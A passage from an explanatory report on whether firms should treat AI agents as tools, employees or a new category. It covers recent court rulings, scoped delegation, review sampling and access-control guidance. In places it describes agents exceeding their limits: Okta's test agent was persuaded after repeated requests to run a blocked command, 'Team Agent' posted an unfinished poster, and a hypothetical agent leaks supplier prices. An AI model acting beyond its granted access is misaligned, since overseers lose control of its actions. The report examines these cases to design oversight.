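The case is still open, and the 2024 ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated. According to HR Dive, the court preliminarily certified a nationwide group action over age discrimination in 2025, and in January 2026 Workday argued that the age law does not let job applicants bring this kind of claim. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that the court only partly granted Workday's request to dismiss claims. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 a magistrate judge had ruled on discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

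In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the court called the AI system a tool. Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for users. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the assistant, in March 2026 under federal and California computer crime laws.

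The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on August 4, 2026. It held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user was therefore the person who accessed Amazon's computers.

The product's design was crucial to the ruling. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the user's browser communicated with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers never did so directly. An agent that logs in from its supplier's servers might get a different ruling. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

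On September 10, the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeal was only about the temporary order, so the lawsuit continues in the lower court.

The three rulings answered different legal questions, so the same software could be a user's tool under a hacking law while its vendor is an employer's agent under a discrimination law. None of the rulings made the software itself the responsible party. A firm should not expect that calling its invoice agent a contractor will protect it from claims by an unpaid supplier.

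The Amazon case also shows that a worker may need permission from someone other than the client. A homeowner can hire an electrician, but the building manager may insist on an accredited one. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses a similar arrangement for AI agents that work inside people's online accounts. If platforms alone decide which agents to admit, they can protect their systems but also shut out useful agents after users and developers have invested in them. If users alone decide, an agent's supplier may spend too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on others.

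Zhang and Xu's compromise would protect agents that meet standards such as clear authorisation, an audit trail and the user's ability to revoke access, and would let platforms refuse the rest. They support it with a theoretical model and illustrative simulations, not data from platforms.

### Contract terms as access rules

A firm can apply a contractor's terms to an agent even if the agent has no legal status. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) defines several ways a person can delegate authority to an AI agent, and three of them correspond closely to terms in a contractor's agreement.

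| Contractor's term | Form of delegation | Example for an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | Scoped: the agent gets only some of the person's permissions | Read September's invoices and purchase orders |
| End date | Temporal: the authority expires at a set time | One hour |
| Limit on subcontracting | Depth-bounded: the authority can pass down at most K further steps | K = 0, so the agent cannot pass it on |
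| Acceptance of results | None | A clerk checks the batch before anyone pays |

A depth limit restricts the length of the chain but not the total number of agents. With K = 1, the invoice agent could pass its authority to one other agent or to 50. If every agent could appoint three more, K = 2 would allow 12 subcontractors, three appointed by the invoice agent and nine by those three. A firm that wants at most two subcontractors therefore needs a separate limit on their number.

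In Ibrahim and Li's system, authority can pass from a person to an agent and from one agent to another, but never from an agent to a person. That rules out a case Kolt raises, in which an AI agent hires a human to do something the agent cannot do itself.

The system lets an agent open a folder only if the agent belongs to two groups:

agents that may read the folder = agents working in the folder's scope ∩ agents with authority from someone who may read it.

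The symbol ∩ means that an agent must be in both groups. Ibrahim and Li's example is a one-hour grant for a folder of engineering documents. A similar grant for invoices, with a depth limit added, might work like this:

1. Priya, a payables clerk, can read the September invoices and the payroll files. The two folders belong to different scopes.
2. At 2:00, Priya delegates authority to the invoice agent for one hour, with K = 0. The system starts a session for the agent in the September invoices scope.
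3. At 2:20, the agent asks for an invoice. It is in both groups, so the system allows the request.
4. At 2:30, it asks for a payroll file. Priya may read the file, but the agent's session is not in the payroll scope, so the system refuses.
5. At 2:40, it tries to pass its authority to a translation agent. The system refuses because K = 0.
6. At 3:00, Priya's delegation expires. The agent drops out of the second group and loses access, even if its session is still open.

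This is narrower than ordinary delegated access, under which the agent might have opened the payroll file because Priya can. It also adjusts automatically, so if Priya moved to another department at 2:30 and lost her access to the invoices, the agent would lose access too. Ibrahim and Li contrast this with access tokens, whose contents stay fixed once a system has issued them.

The end date only stops new access. If the agent has copied invoices into its memory or another file, the copies remain after 3:00. Human contractors often have to return or destroy a client's documents at the end of a job, and a firm would need an equivalent step for the agent. Short-term access can also expire before the job is finished. Someone who has to renew it every hour may start doing so without thinking, as people do with other permission requests.

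### Judging the work by its results

The table lists no form of delegation for accepting results because acceptance is a matter of oversight, not access. Ibrahim and Li include group delegation, in which several people must approve a grant of authority to the agent, but those people don't approve its finished work. A firm could copy all three access terms without ever checking what the agent delivered.

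How well acceptance works depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes tasks by how easily someone can verify the outcome and whether anyone can undo it. Software can check a mathematical proof, so the client needs little trust in whoever wrote it. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so it requires either a trusted worker or expensive oversight. Tasks such as sending an email or making a financial trade need stricter limits because nobody can reverse them. The client of an invoice agent has to check its work before the agent makes a payment, because the money may be impossible to recover afterward.

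Checking a small part of the finished work can miss a lot. Suppose an agent delivers 500 invoice matches, ten of them wrong, and a clerk checks 20 at random. The clerk has about a 34% chance of finding at least one error. Checking 100 raises the chance to about 90%, but finds only two of the ten errors on average. Two errors may be enough to justify rejecting the batch, but correcting it would require finding the other eight.

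Good results can also hide bad conduct. An agent could match every invoice correctly and still send one supplier's prices to another. The clerk who accepted the batch wouldn't notice, because the evidence would be in the logs of what the agent opened and sent. Narrow access makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because even September's invoices contain prices.

Experience with outsourcing suggests that clients can lose the ability to judge the work they buy. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, an essay on delegating to AI, Spinellis (2026) argues that a firm needs to keep enough expertise to specify the work, assess its quality and replace the supplier. Boeing relied on suppliers around the world for major sections of its 787, and the programme ran nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget. According to Spinellis, outsourcing weakened Boeing's ability to see problems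 and fix them at their source.

The 787 also involved many other innovations, so it is unclear how much of the delay outsourcing caused. Even so, an accounts team that stops matching invoices itself may eventually lose the ability to tell a good batch from a bad one. Spinellis adds that an agent can make thousands of changes before a person would finish one, so a client who waits for delivery may find the same mistake throughout the work.

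A contractor's access can also be much wider than its purpose suggests. In 2013, intruders entered the network of the US retailer Target with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor, which used its connection for tasks such as billing and project management. The intruders stole data on about 40 million payment cards. A 2014 staff report for the US Senate's commerce committee concluded that Target appeared to have missed several automated warnings and had not properly isolated its most sensitive systems. A contract that limits an agent to September's invoices will not help much if the agent's account can reach the rest of the network.

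An agent with contractor-style access can still be closely supervised, but the supervision costs money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that for high-stakes tasks, the cost of rigorous monitoring could make a human worker cheaper than an AI agent. A firm that chose an agent to save money would then be tempted to skip the monitoring.

### An untested label

No published experiment appears to have tested the label "contractor" for an AI agent, so it is not known whether the word would lead people to narrow the agent's access or check its work less. Neither the organisation chart experiment nor the chatbot metaphor experiments included a contractor.

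Treating an agent as a contractor could make people more or less cautious. They may see it as an outsider and share fewer files with it, or see it as a specialist and defer to it. The label might also lead to tighter limits on access but less checking. A manager could reasonably give a contractor access to only one folder, then assume that the contractor's firm had already checked the work. An AI agent may have no such firm behind it, or the firm may be a software supplier that never sees the work.

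Researchers could add a contractor to the organisation chart experiment. One group of managers would read that an AI employee drafted the documents, and another that an AI contractor did. The two descriptions should otherwise match, including the agent's name and how long it has worked with the manager. The managers could also choose which folders the agent may open and for how long, so that researchers can measure how much access managers give the agent as well as how much they check its work.

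## Should organisations call agents tools, employees or something new?

People who disagree about what to call AI agents recommend fairly similar controls. Advocates of "tool", "employee" and a new category all want it to be clear which humans answer for an agent. They disagree more about whether the label itself does harm. Researchers have tested few of these controls.

### The case for "tool"

Calling an agent a tool reminds people that they are responsible for what it does. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, that computers are "never liable or accountable" in any legal system. He gives the example of the US Air Force, which stopped calling its drones "unmanned" or "autonomous" and began calling them "remotely piloted vehicles" to clarify who was responsible. It is not clear whether the new name changed how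 anyone flew the drones.

Shneiderman also thinks the word "teammate" leads designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do well. One team worked on a rescue robot that would describe its video to operators in text messages, although they would have learned more, and faster, from watching the video. Oversight of agents could suffer in the same way. A clerk may find it harder to check an invoice agent's work from friendly sentences than from a screen that shows each invoice beside its purchase order.

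In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2026) called any computer "just a tool (or a supertool)" and proposed adding control panels with buttons, menus and sliders to chatbots, partly to make users' responsibility clearer. This advice is for designers, and Shneiderman does not object to users describing their computers as teammates.

Emma Wiles and her co-authors are more concerned with what managers say. Wiles told HCAMag that "every agent is owned by a person", who should be held responsible if it does something wrong. Kropp and colleagues add that treating AI as an employee does not meaningfully increase people's intention to use it. Wiles and colleagues are more permissive in their research paper, where they accept that some firms will want AI employees. They recommend that these firms name an accountable human for each agent, set minimum review standards for high-stakes decisions,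 and ensure that second reviews add to careful checking instead of replacing it.

The word "tool" is a problem because an agent can act when nobody is using it. A clerk knows when they have used a spreadsheet, but may not know that an agent emailed 30 suppliers overnight. Qadri and colleagues point out that with an ordinary tool, a person starts each action and sets its limits. In reply to Shneiderman, Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, agreed that AI is literally a tool, but said that a hammer does not change what people believe they know or obscure who is accountable.

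Making users responsible also does little good if they cannot supervise the agent. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) lists four things that effective oversight requires:

- knowing what the system can and cannot do
- seeing what it does
- being able to control it
- stepping in soon enough when it fails.

Users who lack these may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures that others caused, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The research took place in a computational biology laboratory. A summary posted by the Social Science Research Council recommends that those who build and deploy agents share responsibility for oversight.

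Shneiderman's examples suggest that people can keep control of highly automated machines. NASA's Mars rovers detect obstacles themselves while people direct them from Earth. But the rovers have dozens of operators, and a firm may buy an invoice agent so that it can employ fewer clerks. "Tool" is the right word for an agent's legal position, but calling the agent a tool does not give the remaining clerks the time or information they need to control it.

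### The case for "employee" or "teammate"

Managers already know how to bring a new person into a team, and advocates of the employee category want them to do the same with agents. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (2026), Joseph Fuller of Harvard recommends treating agents "less like new technology and more like employees". He argues that this helps leaders decide which work to leave to people and makes staff more willing to adopt agents. Each agent would have a job description, performance measures and a human supervisor, and would start as an intern that must prove itself.

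In *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members*, Telang, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) apply the idea to access as well. They recommend giving an agent its own identity, limited permissions and a clear owner. They also recommend constraining its unpredictable output with fixed rules, keeping an audit trail and increasing its autonomy gradually.

The consultants Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) defend the word "teammate" in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*. They describe five ways people think of agents and a risk that comes with each.

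| The agent as | What the person does | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Gives it a narrow task and checks the output | Too little supervision as the agent gains autonomy |
| Intern | Explains the work, checks closely and adds duties over time | Wasting time on work it already does reliably |
| Service provider | Sets the result, the limits and when it must ask | Losing sight of how it does the work |
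| Teammate | Works with it continuously | Assuming it shares responsibility or knows the context |
| Expert | Asks for its analysis | Failing to question it |

Ferrazzi and Smith think the right model depends on the task, so an invoice agent might be a service provider for routine invoices and an intern for those in foreign currencies. They reply to Wiles that firms should take the word "teammate" more seriously instead of abandoning it. But they also say the word does not specify how much authority a firm should give an agent or how closely to supervise it, which leaves the word with little practical use. They mention their own research on the five models but do not describe their methods.

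Some writing in favour of the employee category is close to advertising. Workday's *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake* warns that treating an agent as a tool invites "security risks and confusion", while onboarding it will "unlock incredible potential". Workday sells software for managing staff, so it stands to gain if firms manage agents the same way. The article's one real argument is that no firm would advertise a job with duties as vague as those it gives some agents. Defining an agent's duties clearly is good advice, but it applies equally to buying software.

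An objection to calling agents employees is that nobody can discipline an agent or threaten to fire it. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that a firm would not penalise an AI for a mistake, but that the mistake was "not on you as a human, it's on the technology", which would leave nobody accountable for it.

Advocates can reply that their measures do not depend on the agent fearing for its job. A job description limits what people ask the agent to do, and the firm can discipline the person who supervises it. *Onboard an AI Agent Like an Intern*, from the human resources research group i4cp, recommends a responsible manager for every agent and a quarterly review of its permissions, both of which many service accounts have lacked.

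This reply works, but it makes the category less important, because a firm could take all these steps and still call the agent software. The employee category might still help if it prompted managers to take them, but the organisation chart experiment offers little support for that. About 85% of managers in the AI tool group were willing to give feedback or coaching to whoever or whatever had drafted the documents. The "AI employee" label raised this share by about two percentage points at firms without agents on their charts and five at firms with them, and neither increase was statistically significant. The human label raised it by eight points.

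The two sides disagree most directly about naming agents. Fuller recommends it to clarify agents' roles and accountability. Krass reports that when an agent called Kevin makes an error at one firm, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The experiment cannot settle this disagreement because it did not test ALEX-3's name separately from its reporting line and six months of history.

### The case for a new category

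Qadri and colleagues think "tool" misleadingly implies that a firm need not reorganise anything, while "teammate" misleadingly implies that people and agents can work together as equals. They would treat an agent as a "new non-human organizational actor", one that can take part in work but has no feelings, no stake in its relationships and little grasp of unwritten rules. People behave well at work partly because they feel shame and care about their reputation. Because agents lack these motives, Qadri and colleagues suggest relying on predictable systems and clear chains of control.

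Their proposals include separate permissions for agents, visible markers on what agents do in shared chats, and a simple way to undo a series of agent actions. They also recommend giving the agent a defined place in the hierarchy, getting the team's consent before an agent joins, and adopting a code of conduct that reserves some actions for humans.

Some security writers think firms already have most of the rules they need. Hale's *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* (2026) suggests reframing existing knowledge. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) argues in more detail that controlling agents' access "isn't a new problem that requires new tools". Firms already use privileged access management software, which grants powerful accounts access only when someone needs it, limits what those accounts can do and records the session.

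Okta demonstrated this with an agent that investigated a possible break-in on a server:

1. A security analyst logged in with a second factor and gave the agent the task.
2. The agent obtained a token that identified both the analyst and the agent.
3. Okta's software checked the token against its rules and issued a certificate that soon expired. The agent never held a readable copy.
4. The agent connected through a gateway, which was its only route to the server, and used an account that existed only for that session.

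The agent was allowed to read some files but not change anything. In testing, it refused on its own judgement to read the server's password file. When someone asked it to analyse a map of a program's memory, which sounded like a normal part of an investigation, it agreed after a few attempts, but the server's rules blocked the command. This is one demonstration by a company that sells the software, but it shows why a limit should not depend on whether the agent finds a request reasonable.

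Okta partly accepts the argument for a new category, because it wants every record to identify both the human and the agent. Its design also relies on a person to start each session, so the demonstration does not show how to control an agent that acts unprompted. Narrower permissions would have stopped Team Agent from posting the unfinished poster only if they had also stopped it from reading the file. Existing rules may therefore be enough to govern much of an agent's access, while the proposals by Qadri and colleagues matter more for its conduct and oversight.

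### Permissions without a category

A firm could instead limit each action an agent takes without deciding which category the agent belongs to. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), the guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents.

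The Five Eyes agencies recommend controls that don't depend on what a firm calls its agents. PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes their advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

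For an invoice agent, the settings might look like this:

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Likely harm from an error | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a match | Yes | Small | Allow it and check a sample |
| Email a supplier | No | Usually small | Allow standard messages and ask about others |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Only until the next payment | Large | Two people approve |
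| Pay a supplier | Often not | Large | A person approves |

The settings could then change as evidence accumulates, like the ceiling on an agent's share of tasks in *Minimal Oversight*. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) models a similar policy, in which an agent's authority grows when outside checks show that it is more accurate but barely changes when only its stated confidence rises.

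Reviewers should also spend their time where they will find the most errors. Suppose a clerk can check 60 invoice matches, and 1% of domestic matches and 8% of foreign-currency matches are wrong. Checking 60 domestic matches will find 0.6 errors on average, compared with 4.8 for 60 foreign-currency ones and 2.7 for an even split. A single label for the whole agent gives the clerk no reason to concentrate on foreign-currency invoices.

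Staff will call the agent something even if the firm doesn't choose a term. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* points out that common terms such as "assistant" and "agent" have already encouraged people to see AI as human. If the firm says nothing, each person may choose a different category, as Team Agent's users did.

The choice of category matters little for limits that software enforces. Okta's server would have blocked the same command whether the analyst thought of the agent as a tool or a colleague. But software cannot make a reviewer pay attention, so a firm that leaves the category open still has to deal with the possibility that the word people use for an agent may affect how carefully they check its work.

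Setting rules by action can also go wrong. In Yan's experiment, people who set such rules blocked less overreach than people who decided case by case, largely because they chose "ask first" and then said yes. A company's administrators might write stricter rules, but Yan did not test administrators.

### Evidence for the proposed remedies

| Measure | Some of its advocates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
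| Not calling the agent an employee | Kropp and colleagues | One experiment, with a clear effect on checking only at firms with agents on their charts |
| A named owner or supervisor | Wiles and colleagues, Fuller, i4cp | No known test of its effect on checking |
| Minimum review standards | Wiles and colleagues | No known test |
| Second reviews that add to the first | Wiles and colleagues | No known test, since the experiment had no second reviewer |
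| Staged autonomy | Fuller, Telang and colleagues, Qadri and colleagues | Interviews and models, but no known comparison with teams that did not use it |
| Limits enforced by software | Okta, Telang and colleagues | Okta's demonstration and Compass Security's tests of Microsoft's system |
| A code of conduct for agents | Qadri and colleagues | No known test |

Naming an owner is the most popular remedy, and it could plausibly work because people scrutinise material harder when they expect others to judge them. However, People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model* argues that formally naming someone achieves less than it seems to. A manager who tells an agent what to achieve and lets it decide how has made few decisions to defend. In the organisation chart experiment, managers at smaller firms also shifted some blame onto the AI without checking noticeably worse, so shifting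 the blame back might not improve their checking.

An owner also needs enough time. Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to establish how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without becoming too tired. Until that limit is known, a firm could make one person the owner of 50 agents and still claim to have followed the advice.

Researchers could easily adapt the experiment to test this remedy. Managers at firms with agents on their organisation charts would all read about the AI employee ALEX-3, but half would also read that they are its named owner and will answer for its errors. If this restored the full seven points of lost accuracy, about 110 managers per group would give the researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Only 23% of the managers surveyed worked at such firms, so finding 220 would mean screening nearly 1,000. If naming an owner restored only half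 the loss, the researchers would need about four times as many managers.

Minimum review standards have to specify something a firm can measure, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers find. A firm could plant ten errors a month in the agent's drafts and expect each reviewer to find at least seven, as long as it removed any they missed before the drafts went further. But ten errors are too few to judge someone on a single month, because a reviewer who finds 70% of errors in the long run would still miss the target in about 35% of months.

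Staged autonomy appeals to people on several sides of the argument. Some users in the Team Agent interviews wanted it, but the interviews do not show that it prevents errors. Ferrazzi and Smith advise firms to state what would justify changing an agent's role. Firms should include what would move the agent back a stage, such as an update to the underlying model or a run of missed errors, because otherwise its access may only grow.
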